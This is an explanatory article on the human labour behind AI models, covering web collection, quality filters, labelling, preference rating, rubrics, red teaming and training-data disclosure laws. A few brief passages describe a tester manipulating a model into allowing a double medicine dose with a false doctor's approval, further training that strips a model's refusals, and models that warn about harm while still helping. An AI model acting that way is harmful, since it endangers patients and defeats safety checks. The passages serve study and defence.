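# Human input in building AI models: collection, labelling, moderation, preference rating and quality assurance

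## What human work goes into an AI model?

AI models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude get most of their behaviour from examples. Programmers write the code that runs a model, but nobody writes rules for how it should answer a question about fever or repair a spreadsheet. The model learns this from text and from scores on its own attempts, and people help produce much of both. Some choose which web pages to use. Others write sample answers, label harmful posts, compare pairs of replies, write marking schemes, or spend weeks trying to make the finished model misbehave.

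A data worker is anyone a company pays to produce, label, compare or check data for an AI model. Those who label data are called annotators, and those who judge a model's answers are called raters. AI developers employ some data workers directly, but they buy much of the work from data vendors, which recruit workers and sell their output. Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* gives Scale AI and Surge AI as examples of vendors. It also distinguishes workers who label everyday material from experts, such as doctors who label medical data.

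This definition leaves out many people a model depends on. Someone who answered health questions on a forum in 2012 may have contributed a good deal to a model, but nobody paid her to make training data. Data & Society (2024) also lists data workers separately from the creators whose content developers gather.

### What training changes

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and code that uses them to estimate which token (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark) comes next in a text. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". At first the model's guesses are close to random. As the training program works through the examples, it adjusts the weights slightly to make the real next words more probable. After millions of sentences, "right" and "around" become the most probable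 words to fill the blank.

Data workers' examples adjust a model's weights rather than adding facts or rules to it directly. A sample answer about a child's fever changes weights that the model also uses for questions about dogs and tax, so examples on one subject can alter its manner on others, sometimes in ways nobody intended. OpenAI states that the weights hold no copies of the training text, though it also removes duplicates from that text to lower the risk that a model repeats it. Once training stops, the weights don't change until somebody trains the model again.

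### The phases in order

Suppose a parent types, "My four-year-old has a fever. I gave her paracetamol two hours ago. Can I give her more?" The usual instructions are to leave at least four hours between doses. A good reply includes advice to wait, and probably questions about how strong the medicine is and how the child seems.

Development starts with pretraining, the first and largest phase, in which a model with random weights learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. For GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model that OpenAI released in September 2026, the collection came to more than 10 trillion tokens of text, according to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026). *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) writes the quantity that pretraining pushes up as

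$$J_{\text{PT}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})\right]$$

Here θ is the model's weights, x is a text of T tokens, and the term inside the sum is the log probability that the model assigns to each token given the ones before it. Nothing in the formula measures truth or usefulness. The resulting base model might follow the parent's question with a question from another parent, because forum pages often list several questions in a row. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) points out that a pretrained model also tends to reproduce the harmful and biased speech in its data.

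Supervised fine-tuning uses nearly the same arithmetic on different material. Each prompt is paired with a demonstration, which is an answer that a person wrote or edited. The training program raises the probability of the answer's tokens given the prompt. After enough demonstrations, the model answers questions instead of continuing their text.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, each answer is scored, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a reward model, a second model that has learned from raters' comparisons to predict which answers people prefer. The score can also be a verifiable reward, which a program computes by running a test or comparing the result with a known answer. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on this phase, notes that developers often skip preference training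 when a program can check the outcome. It also notes that reinforcement learning "cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes", which helps explain the order of the phases. If the model never asks how strong the medicine is, no score can reward it for asking, so it must first learn from a few demonstrations to ask at least some of the time.

Then people test the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its newest models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, reports that the company ran most of the tests itself and that outside evaluators' findings also contribute to the decision to launch. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop dangerous weapons.

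At deployment, the developer builds the model into a product with a user interface and, usually, content filters. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this step system integration. Human work at this stage can change what users see without changing the model's weights. For example, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable has extra safeguards that block certain biology and cybersecurity tasks.

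### A map of the work

The table uses the parent's question to illustrate eight kinds of human work. The last column matters most for the rest of the subject, because the same medical knowledge has quite different effects depending on whether it is used as text to imitate, a filter, a reward or grounds for a release decision.

| Kind of work | What the person does | Product | How it enters the model |
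|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Includes a health service's page on children's fever medicine and leaves out a site that sells miracle cures | A body of text that contains the page | As text to imitate, in pretraining |
| Labelling | Marks a sample of medical pages as reliable or unreliable | Labelled pages, from which a classifier (an automatic sorter) learns | As a filter, when the classifier sorts the pages that nobody has read |
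| Written answers | A nurse writes a full reply to the parent: wait until four hours have passed, and check the strength on the bottle | A demonstration | As text to imitate, in supervised fine-tuning |
| Moderation | Reads a post that urges parents to double the dose and marks it as dangerous | Harmful examples, sorted by category | As a filter, on training text and on messages in the finished product |
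| Preference rating | Reads two of the model's replies, one curt and correct, the other warm and vague, and picks the better one | A preference comparison | As a reward, by way of the reward model |
| Rubric and task writing | A paediatrician gives 5 points for stating the four-hour gap and takes off 8 for allowing a dose now; or sets a dosing problem with one right number | A rubric (a list of weighted criteria), or a task with a known answer | As a reward, which a grader or a program computes |
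| Checking the data | A second clinician goes through a sample and finds a demonstration that gives the gap as two hours | Corrections, rejected items, error rates | As a filter on other people's work |
| Testing the model | Claims that a doctor has approved a double dose, or mentions in passing that the child is hard to wake | Test scores and records of failures | As a decision to release the model, hold it back or add safeguards |

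Unlike the nurse's demonstration, which gives the full text of a good reply, a preference comparison records only which answer the rater preferred. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer is often just the better of two, and both may be wrong. If raters keep picking the warm, vague reply to the parent, the reward will favour vagueness, even though no rater wrote a vague sentence or endorsed vagueness as a rule. Developers still have good reason to collect comparisons, because most people can tell a better answer from a worse one far more easily than they can write a good one.

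Filtering out a post about double doses of a medicine removes a bad example from the training data, but it does not teach the model the right dose. Labels also have uses besides filtering. In a vision system for cars, the model learns to output labels such as "pedestrian" or "cyclist" itself.

The clearest medical precedent for rubrics is HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations. Each criterion carries positive or negative points, and the reviewer records whether a reply met it (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, 2025). According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians in 60 countries helped build the test, which has 5,000 conversations. HealthBench measures models, so it belongs in the testing row, but the same kind of rubric becomes a reward if a developer trains on the points.

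Developers' disclosures confirm some of this work but give few details. Anthropic uses crowd workers for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. OpenAI reports that it and its vendors created data for GPT-6 Astra, some of it with experienced professionals and meant to represent real knowledge work. It does not say how many professionals took part or how much of the training data they made.

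### Why the stages form a loop

Raters judge answers that the current model has just written. Training on their judgments changes the model's weights and therefore its answers, so the old comparisons gradually go out of date. Suppose the first round of ratings leads the model to state the four-hour gap every time, but it now lectures the parent for three paragraphs. The first round's comparisons don't cover that fault because the model didn't have it yet. Lambert therefore considers it important for preference data to be on-policy, meaning that raters judge answers from the model in training or a close relative of it. Vendors deliver such data in weekly batches, over perhaps six weeks in a typical contract, and the buyer trains and adjusts as the batches come in. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point about production systems, where developers keep updating the preference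 data, test prompts, safety policies and reward models.

Testing can also produce training data. If a tester gets the model to allow a double dose by claiming that a doctor approved it, a data worker can write the reply the model should have given, and that reply can serve as a demonstration in the next round of fine-tuning. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Badillo-Urquiola, 2026) treats red teaming, the deliberate attempt to make a model behave badly, as a form of data work in which people's choices of prompts and categories help determine what counts as harmful.

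People who use AI products also contribute to the development of new models. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on difficult requests drawn partly from real use of its products. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 states that chats may be used for training when a user sends feedback, for instance with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, or otherwise allows it. OpenAI also generated some of GPT-6 Astra's training data with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, so the work that data workers did on those earlier models probably influences the new one indirectly, though that influence would be very hard to trace.

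### Other ways to draw the map

*A typology of artificial intelligence data work* (Muldoon, Cant and colleagues, 2024) gives a comparable breakdown of the stages: collection, curation, annotation, quality assurance, model training, and finally evaluation and verification. The researchers observed the work and interviewed 46 workers and managers in Kenya and Uganda at Sama, an outsourcing company that labels data. They also sort the organisations involved into six types, according to whether the workers are employees or a self-employed online crowd, and whether the organiser is a general contractor, a specialist in AI data or the AI company itself. Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, is a general contractor with a crowd.

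Much of the pipeline that Muldoon and colleagues describe matches the table. The biggest difference is that it has no separate place for preference ratings or rubrics. A rater would presumably fall under evaluation, and the nurse's written reply might count as collection, which for them includes creating text. They also make curation its own stage, in which workers pick out, for example, the clearest street footage before anyone labels it. These differences arise mostly because Sama specialises in images and video, and Muldoon and colleagues themselves expect the pipeline to look different for language. They exclude engineers, as well as social media moderators whose work never feeds an AI system, and the moderation row above leaves out those moderators too. They describe data work as often going to low-paid and marginalised workers, which fits the annotators they met better than it fits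 the paediatrician.

The boundaries between training stages are partly convention, even among engineers. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open language model, lists pretraining, "midtraining" and an extension to longer texts before fine-tuning. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) instead uses one formulation for both fixed data and the model's own output, with no separate algorithm for each stage.

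The data used in earlier stages of training can strongly affect how well later stages work. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment, OctoThinker, in which the same reinforcement learning recipe greatly improved reasoning in Alibaba's Qwen models but failed on Meta's Llama models. According to the guide, Qwen's mid-training data had a high proportion of worked reasoning and Llama's did not, so only Qwen already had a habit of correcting itself, which the reward could strengthen. A team that examined only its reward data would have missed the cause, which was the text people had selected for an earlier stage.

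## How is training material collected?

Developers get training material mainly from the open web, collections they license, people they pay to produce it, and their own users' conversations. In each case a person decides what to include, often someone who has never heard of the model.

### Who decides what goes in

Most pretraining text comes from the web. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) puts the share at 82% for both OpenAI's GPT-3 and Meta's first LLaMA model. Site owners decide what to publish, and crawlers (programs that visit and copy pages) collect it. OpenAI and Anthropic run their own crawlers, while many other developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive of website snapshots dating back to 2007. Crawlers can also collect images, often with a caption by the page's author that then serves as a description of the picture.

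Engineers then write rules for what to throw away. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company Hugging Face did this with 96 Common Crawl snapshots. The team stripped menus and boilerplate from the pages, dropped adult sites and text that didn't look like English, and removed duplicates. To choose between rules, they trained more than 70 small models and compared the test scores of models that differed only in their data. They were surprised to find that removing duplicates across all the snapshots at once cut about 90% of a snapshot from 2013 and left text that was worse than what they had removed, with more ads and lists of keywords. Pages that never turned up in a later crawl were often junk, so the team went back to removing duplicates within each snapshot separately.

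Ordinary readers sometimes select training material without knowing it. For GPT-2, OpenAI collected web pages that people had linked to in Reddit posts with at least three upvotes.

When a developer licenses a collection, the publisher or archive decides what to offer and the developer decides what to buy. Editors have already done much of the selection by choosing what to publish. Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), a law firm's alert on a new disclosure law, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic list nonpublic data from third-party partners but do not identify specific datasets. Some training data also includes unlicensed books. Books3, a collection used to train several open models, appears to come from a pirated file of copyrighted e-books.

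Developers have the most control over material they commission. A company that wants its assistant to answer a parent's question about fever medicine by phone might order 200 hours of speech from parents in Glasgow and Lagos, with a child crying in the background of some recordings. The company specifies the accents, noise and subjects in its guidelines, the vendor picks the speakers, and the speakers choose their own words unless they have a script. Similarly, a robotics company might pay people to wear a camera while they fold laundry. Anything the company forgets to request, such as left-handed people, will be included only by chance.

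When training material comes from user conversations, users choose the subjects, and the developer decides which chats to keep and what to do with them. Consent rules determine whose chats are available. According to Goodwin, the user data described in OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures is subject to opt-outs. Under an opt-out, people who never look at their settings stay in the data. If a developer used only chats with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the data would come mostly from people who bother to rate responses.

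### How a quality filter works

A crawl holds far more text than anyone could read, so people make a few choices, which quality filters then apply to hundreds of millions of pages.

First, people pick examples of good text. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt GPT-3's filter from OpenAI's description of it. Their good examples were 80 million words each from Wikipedia, from books and from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. Their bad examples were 240 million words taken at random from Common Crawl. Nobody had judged those pages to be bad, so even an excellent page in the sample counted as a bad example.

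Next, a classifier learns to tell the two piles apart. Theirs was a logistic regression, which gives a page x the score

$$P(\text{high quality}\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+\sum_j w_j f_j(x))}}$$

Here each $f_j(x)$ measures how much the page uses a particular word or short run of words, and training sets the weights $w_j$ and the constant $b$. Phrases common in the good pile get positive weights, which push the score towards 1. The classifier correctly sorted 91.7% of the documents that were not used in training.

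Finally, someone picks a threshold, and the filter removes pages that score below it. The choice greatly affects how much text is left. With a similar filter, Longpre and colleagues kept 91% of a web dataset at their mildest setting and 46% at their strictest.

The threshold also changes the mix. Take 500,000 news pages and 500,000 forum pages, and suppose the filter keeps 40% of the news and 10% of the forum pages. That leaves 200,000 news pages and 50,000 forum pages, so the forum share has fallen from 50% to 20%. In general, if forum pages start with share s, and the filter keeps a fraction $k_f$ of them and $k_n$ of the news, their new share is

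$$s'=\frac{s\,k_f}{s\,k_f+(1-s)\,k_n}$$

If a stricter threshold kept 20% of the news and 2% of the forum pages, the forum share would drop to 9%, even if nobody had decided that the model should be trained on less forum text. But forums may be where parents describe a feverish child in their own words, and a model trained on fewer of those posts could be worse at interpreting such descriptions.

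Some newer filters use a model's judgments instead of a set of good examples. For FineWeb-Edu, an educational selection from FineWeb, people wrote the scoring criteria and a Llama model applied them. *EngGPT2* (2026), the technical report on a language model that used the data, states that Llama scored 450,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, a smaller classifier learned to predict those scores, and a threshold of 3 removed about 92% of the original dataset.

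### Whose writing gets through

Gururangan and colleagues ran their copy of GPT-3's filter on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers, which they chose because each paper could be linked to census data about its area. Opinion pieces about Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than those about food. Articles that used "I" or "you" scored about 5 points lower.

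Schools in richer, more urban and better-educated places also scored higher, though each factor had a small effect. With other factors held constant, doubling local home values went with a rise of about 1 point, as did a 17-percentage-point increase in the share of adults with degrees. All the factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools. But they tend to occur together, so a rural school in a poor county loses points on several of them at once.

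The filter's scores didn't track other measures of good writing very well, which weakens the argument that a filter ought to prefer better writing, whoever produces it. Gururangan and colleagues found no significant difference in scores between articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets. On essays from an English proficiency exam, the essay question predicted the filter's score far better than the examiner's mark did. Poetry and plays that had won Pulitzer Prizes scored below fan fiction. The researchers did not train language models on the filtered text, so their experiment measures whose writing gets left out, but not how that affects a model's behaviour.

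A related weakness of filters that score educational value is that writing style can change the score. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep the information the same. About 6% of the pages failed FineWeb-Edu's threshold in their original form but passed after the rewrite. The researchers also asked students to score 100 pages by the criteria that Llama had used, and the students' scores were 0.77 points lower on average. That gap probably overstates the problem, because the researchers picked the pages whose scores had changed most after rewriting.

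Language filters can remove some writing before quality filtering begins. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) points out that language-identification programs are unreliable on minority dialects and on languages with little text online, so an "English only" rule can remove English that the program fails to recognise.

### What selection does to the model

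To find out how these choices affect a model's behaviour, researchers have to train models that differ only in their data, which is expensive. Longpre and colleagues trained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, then fine-tuned and tested them on the same tasks. Their mildest quality filter improved question answering by 2.5% on average, even though it removed 9% of the text. The strictest removed more than half of the text and still improved it by 0.7%. But quality filtering also made models up to 6.7% worse at answering questions about books and made them produce more toxic text. Filters for toxic content, which are trained on people's ratings of online comments, reduced toxic output but also made models worse at recognising it.

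They also varied the sources and the age of the text. Removing Common Crawl, about a quarter of the data, cut average performance by 4.8%. It also made answers to academic questions worse, while removing the academic papers did not. Models did worse on tests from years further from their training data, whether earlier or later, and fine-tuning on recent examples did not fully fix this. These models were tiny by 2026 standards, and a difference of about a percent between two of them could be chance, though the larger effects are harder to dismiss.

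*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) proposes that quality filters help by removing the worst text, and that the remaining text need not closely resemble the chosen examples of good text. In one test, the classifier had learned to favour short documents because its good examples happened to be short.

Leaked test questions may explain some of the gains from quality filtering. Penedo and colleagues found that models trained on FineWeb-Edu did much better on MMLU, a standard test of knowledge. MMLU questions sometimes leak onto the web, and they look very educational. *Gaperon* (2025), the report on a set of French and English models, reports that another popular quality filter ranked every MMLU question checked in the top 5% of documents. Keeping only that top 5% makes a leaked question about 20 times as common in the training data. FineWeb-Edu's classifier also ranked such questions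 highly, so its models may have already seen some of the test, though it is unclear how much of the improvement this explains. Filtering also doesn't always help. In *FineVision* (2025), removing image and text examples with low quality scores generally gave no improvement over using everything.

Developers can also select training data to keep a model from learning certain things. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether models would lack knowledge related to biological weapons if the subject was filtered out of their training data. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each. Their strong filter removed any document containing two or more terms from a list that a language model had compiled from biology papers, which took out 8.42% of the pretraining documents. In a weaker version, a classifier trained partly on expert-labelled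 examples rechecked flagged documents during the last phase of training, so that harmless biology could stay.

The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests, but scored at chance level on hazardous biology when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. The researchers then tried to restore this knowledge with 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted relearning far better than models with safeguards added after pretraining. Further training can remove a refusal and expose knowledge a model still has, but the filtered models had much less knowledge to recover. However, they could still use an answer contained in a passage in the prompt, so a filtered model with a search tool could look up the missing information.

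Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried removing individual tokens from training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. On medical text, their largest token-filtered model did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The token-filtered model scored around chance on medical exam questions and showed no noticeable loss in other subjects. The effect of filtering grew with model size.

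Rathi and Radford found that, after training to refuse medical questions, filtered models refused them better than unfiltered ones, even though the toxicity results suggest that a model has to know about a danger to refuse requests about it. Perhaps a model needs much less knowledge to spot the subject of a question than to answer it, but has to have read many insults to recognise one. Sometimes adding text works better than removing it. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding model-written documents about well-behaved AI improved behaviour more than just filtering out discussion of misbehaving AI.

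### Why prompts need collecting too

Later stages of training need prompts as well as text. In reinforcement learning, the model only gets scores on its answers to the prompts somebody has collected. If a share $p_k$ of the prompts concerns situation k, and $r_k(\theta)$ is the average score a model with weights θ earns there, training pushes up

$$J(\theta)=\sum_k p_k\,r_k(\theta)$$

Suppose 100 out of 10,000 prompts are about children's medicine. Raising the average score on those prompts by 10 points raises the overall average by 0.1 points, about as much as raising the average score on all the other prompts by 0.1 points. If no prompt mentions children, training doesn't directly reward the model for asking how old the patient is. The model may still learn to ask from similar questions about adults, but nobody has checked its answers about children.

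The choice of prompts determines what the model gets to practise. Paid writers can cover situations that are rare or don't exist yet, and a developer can request 500 questions about children's medicine if it thinks of doing so. But people writing prompts to order may produce tidy, complete questions, while a real parent at 3 a.m. might type "gave calpol at 1 still 39 what do i do". User conversations contain plenty of messages like that, but they come only from people who already use the product, for things they think it can do. A parent who gave up after one useless answer won't appear in next month's data. Developers therefore have good reason to use both paid writers and user conversations.

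### What developers have to disclose

Two laws now require developers to describe this material. One of them, the EU's AI Act, requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, in a format set by the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The template has sections for public datasets, licensed private data and material scraped from the web, among others, according to CADE's *EU issues guidance on public summaries of AI training data*. The requirement has applied to new models since August 2025. Models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply, according to datos.gob.es (2025), the Spanish government's open data portal.

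Enforcement began in August 2026, with mixed results so far. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a research project that grades the summaries, found 80 and listed another 46 models that seemed to need one but for which it could find none. The summary for GPT-6 Astra got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and the one for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 got a C and a D+. Pleias, a much smaller developer, got an A+ in both categories for one of its summaries, so the template does allow for detail.

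California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to provide a "high-level summary" of their training datasets. The summary must cover 12 items, including the datasets' sources or owners, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and whether they contain personal information. In its disclosure, as quoted by Goodwin, OpenAI states that its training data includes "data that may be protected by copyright". In its own disclosure, Anthropic describes personal information as "incidentally" present in text from the internet and calls its approach to public content "standard industry practice". The law firm Davis+Gilbert notes that the act sets no specific penalty. xAI has sued California over the act, arguing that forcing a company to reveal trade secrets is an unconstitutional taking of property.

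Developers have an interest in secrecy, since a competitor could copy a good data recipe. Even a full answer to all 12 items could leave out most of what the experiments above found to matter. Under AB 2013, a developer must disclose whether it cleaned its data and for what purpose, but not what the filter's good examples were, what threshold it used or how much text it removed. Voluntary accounts can give just as little detail. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists duplicates, sexual content and personal data among the things its developer filtered out of the pretraining text, but gives no amounts. Readers couldn't tell from such a description whether forum pages make up 50% of a model's web text or 20%.

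## What does a model learn from labels?

A label pairs an item, such as a message or a photo, with an answer that a person chose from a fixed list. Somebody looks at each item, whereas the quality filters described above learned from text that nobody had judged page by page. The list of possible answers matters as much as the person's care in choosing one.

### How a label is made

Suppose a health service wants to sort incoming messages so that urgent ones reach a nurse. It first chooses categories, such as "emergency", "dosing question" and "other", then writes guidelines that define them and settle edge cases. For example, someone might write, "I gave her Calpol at 1 and she won't wake up properly, can I give more?" The sender is asking about a dose but describing an emergency, so the guidelines might require annotators to pick "emergency" whenever a child is hard to wake. The interface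 limits what annotators can record. If it has three buttons and accepts one click, they can't mark two categories or note that they were unsure. Finally, an annotator reads the message and makes a judgment. The dataset keeps the message and the category, but usually not the annotator's reasons.

Label categories are rarely right at first. For *HarmThoughts*, Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wanted to label each sentence of the reasoning that AI models write before responding to harmful requests. They read 691 sentences, noted recurring behaviours, merged overlapping definitions and wrote rules for borderline cases, until they had 16 categories. Even then, annotators needed context to label some sentences. "This activity is illegal and could result in prosecution" counts as acknowledging a risk if the model goes on to refuse, but as "performative safety" if it helps. Annotators couldn't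 have chosen the right label for such sentences in an interface that showed one sentence at a time.

### How ImageNet got its labels

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photos that became the standard test for image recognition in the early 2010s. Its creators took the categories from WordNet, a database that groups English synonyms and arranges the groups from general to specific. By August 2014, ImageNet had 14.2 million images in 21,841 categories, as Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues report in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). For its annual competition, the team chose 1,000 categories, none of which contained another, so "dog" and "whippet" could not both be included.

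To find photos, the team entered each category's names into several image search engines. They found more by adding the name of a broader category ("whippet dog") and by repeating the searches in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Each photo's proposed label was the category whose search had found it.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then checked the proposals. They saw a set of candidate photos with a definition and a Wikipedia link, and picked the ones that contained the object. Several people voted on each photo, with more votes for categories that were harder to agree on, such as "Burmese cat" compared with "cat". To estimate how much agreement each category needed, the team first had at least 10 people vote on a sample of photos. When the team later checked 1,500 of the competition's test photos, they found five errors.

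The team also changed categories and rules that led to inconsistent labels. In a task where workers drew boxes around objects, the team replaced "potted plant", a category from an older dataset, with the narrower "flower pot". Workers boxed only the visible part of an object, because they would have disagreed about where, for example, a person's hidden legs ended.

### How a label changes the model

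A classifier gives each category a score $z_k$ and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If the annotator chose category y, the cross-entropy loss for the item is

$$L=-\log p_y$$

The loss is zero when the model gives the annotator's category a probability of 1, and it grows as that probability falls. Pretraining minimises the same loss, with the next token of the text in place of the annotator's category.

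Take the message about the child who won't wake up properly. The annotator marked it as an emergency, but the model gives "dosing question" the highest score, perhaps because of the word "Calpol". The loss is −log 0.245, or about 1.41. Training lowers it by moving each score against its slope, which is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k}=p_k-\mathbb{1}[k=y]$$

where the last term is 1 for the annotator's category and 0 for the others. Suppose one step moves each score by half its slope:

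| Category | Score before | Probability before | Change in score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency (the label) | 1.0 | 24% | +0.38 | 39% |
| Dosing question | 2.0 | 67% | −0.33 | 52% |
| Other | 0.0 | 9% | −0.05 | 9% |

The loss falls to about 0.95. In practice, training changes the scores by adjusting the model's weights, so this one label also affects messages with similar wording. A wrong label would have moved the model just as far in the wrong direction, because the formula doesn't account for whether the annotator was right.

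Suppose the model can't tell 100 messages apart, and annotators marked 70 of them as emergencies and 30 as dosing questions. If the model gives "emergency" a probability of p and "dosing question" a probability of 1 − p, its average loss is −0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.7. The model therefore learns how often annotators chose each category for items with certain features. It will use any feature that helps predict the labels, even one unrelated to emergencies.

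### What the categories leave out

The health service's model has to divide its probability among three categories. If annotators labelled suspected poisonings "emergency", adding more data labelled the same way won't produce a separate poisoning alert, though relabelling the messages and retraining the model could. Kakkar and colleagues likewise argue that a safety classifier, however well designed, can't identify a kind of harmful behaviour that its training categories omit.

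ImageNet gives each photo only one label, even when the photo shows several objects. For *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues had people re-examine 10,000 of its photos. More than a fifth contained objects from at least two categories. In nearly a third of those, most annotators thought the main object was something other than ImageNet's label. This is consistent with ImageNet's low error rate, because its workers had checked only whether each photo contained the proposed object.

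Image models were about 10% less accurate on photos with several objects. That gap almost disappeared when Tsipras and colleagues accepted the name of any object in the photo. Much of the apparent weakness therefore came from allowing only one right answer.

The models predicted ImageNet's label quite well even on photos where most people would have named a different object. For instance, when a photo showed a soldier in a pickelhaube, a spiked German helmet, people tended to name the military uniform, while the models gave ImageNet's label, "pickelhaube". Tsipras and colleagues suspect that the models had learned a quirk of ImageNet, in which photos labelled "pickelhaube" often show uniforms but photos labelled "military uniform" seldom show the helmet. This pattern helps the models on ImageNet's test but might not help on photos from other sources.

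### Clues that annotators leave behind

When annotators write the items as well as labelling them, their writing can reveal the label. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) tested this on SNLI, a dataset for teaching models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Crowd workers were given a photo caption and asked to write three new sentences: one definitely true given the caption, one that might be true, and one definitely not true. A model has to work out which kind of sentence it has been given, which should require reading the caption.

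The researchers trained a simple classifier on single words and pairs of words, and showed it only the workers' sentences, not the captions. It got 67% right, compared with 34% for always guessing the most common category. On MultiNLI, a similar dataset with more varied sources, it got about 53%, compared with 35% for guessing.

The workers had apparently found quick ways to do the job. To write a false sentence, they often added "nobody" or "no", or claimed that someone was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. To write a true one, they replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". Sentences that might be true tended to be longer, because workers added a reason or purpose.

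The guidelines may have encouraged this. Their sample caption was "Two dogs are running through a field", and their sample true sentence was "There are animals outdoors". "Animal" and "outdoors" were among the strongest clues to a true sentence in the dataset. Gururangan and colleagues think the example primed the workers, which seems likely, though they did not test this with different guidelines.

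They then tested three of the best models of the time, all of which could read the captions. The strongest scored 93.4% on items that the caption-blind classifier had got right and 72.7% on the rest. Some of the rest may simply be difficult, so the gap isn't an exact measure of reliance on clues. The 72.7% score suggests that the model had learned something about inference, but much less than its overall score of 86.5% implied.

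Removing such clues afterwards is hard. If a researcher deletes every false sentence that contains "no", the word becomes a clue to the other two categories instead. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) describes another remedy, which gives less weight in training to items that a model that never sees the caption can answer confidently. Dropping this step lowered accuracy on SNLI by only 0.2 points, but SNLI's test items contain the same clues as its training items, so accuracy on them is a poor measure of the benefit.

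Replacing the workers with a language model doesn't solve the problem either. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), researchers had language models write the sentences, and classifiers that never saw the captions again did far better than guessing. Classifiers trained on one model's sentences also did much better on other models' sentences than on people's, perhaps because language models write in similar ways.

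A model can also learn the habits of individual annotators. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) studied three datasets in which a few prolific annotators had written much of the text. In OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, one annotator wrote 24% of the examples. Adding a code identifying the annotator to every example raised the model's accuracy on OpenBookQA from 52.2% to 56.4%. The gains on MultiNLI and CommonsenseQA were under two points, and the CommonsenseQA gain could be chance. A model could recognise most of the prolific annotators from their writing alone, except in MultiNLI, which had 380 annotators.

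If a model relies on such habits, it should do worse on questions from authors whose work it wasn't trained on. Geva and colleagues therefore held back all the work of a few authors for testing. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than with a random split. The five tests were small, with roughly 40 to 130 questions each, but accuracy dropped in all of them. Results on the other datasets were mixed.

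To test whether the unseen authors had just written harder questions, the researchers moved 10% to 30% of a prolific author's examples into the training data. On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy on that author's remaining examples quickly rose by 10 to 20 points, which would be unlikely if the questions were simply hard. On MultiNLI, accuracy barely changed, so the problem isn't inevitable. Having many authors who share the work more evenly probably helps. Geva and colleagues recommend that different people write the training and test items, because a model can score higher on a test by the same authors if it has learned their style.

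### Labels on the steps of a solution

A single label on a long piece of reasoning reveals little about where it went wrong. Suppose a model has to find a fraction equal to 2/5 whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times its numerator, and writes:

1. Call the numerator x, so the denominator is 3x − 7.
2. Then x/(3x − 7) = 2/5.
3. So 5x = 2(3x − 7).
4. So 5x = 6x − 7.
5. So x = 7.

An annotator marks line 4 as the first wrong line and corrects it to 5x = 6x − 14. The model continues from there and reaches the correct answer, x = 14. *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, by circe, describes a friend who did this work for Outlier, a subsidiary of Scale AI. The friend proposed the questions himself, and the model typically needed up to three or four corrections to reach a sound solution. He earned nothing for questions the model solved quickly, so the data leaned towards problems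 that were hard for the model.

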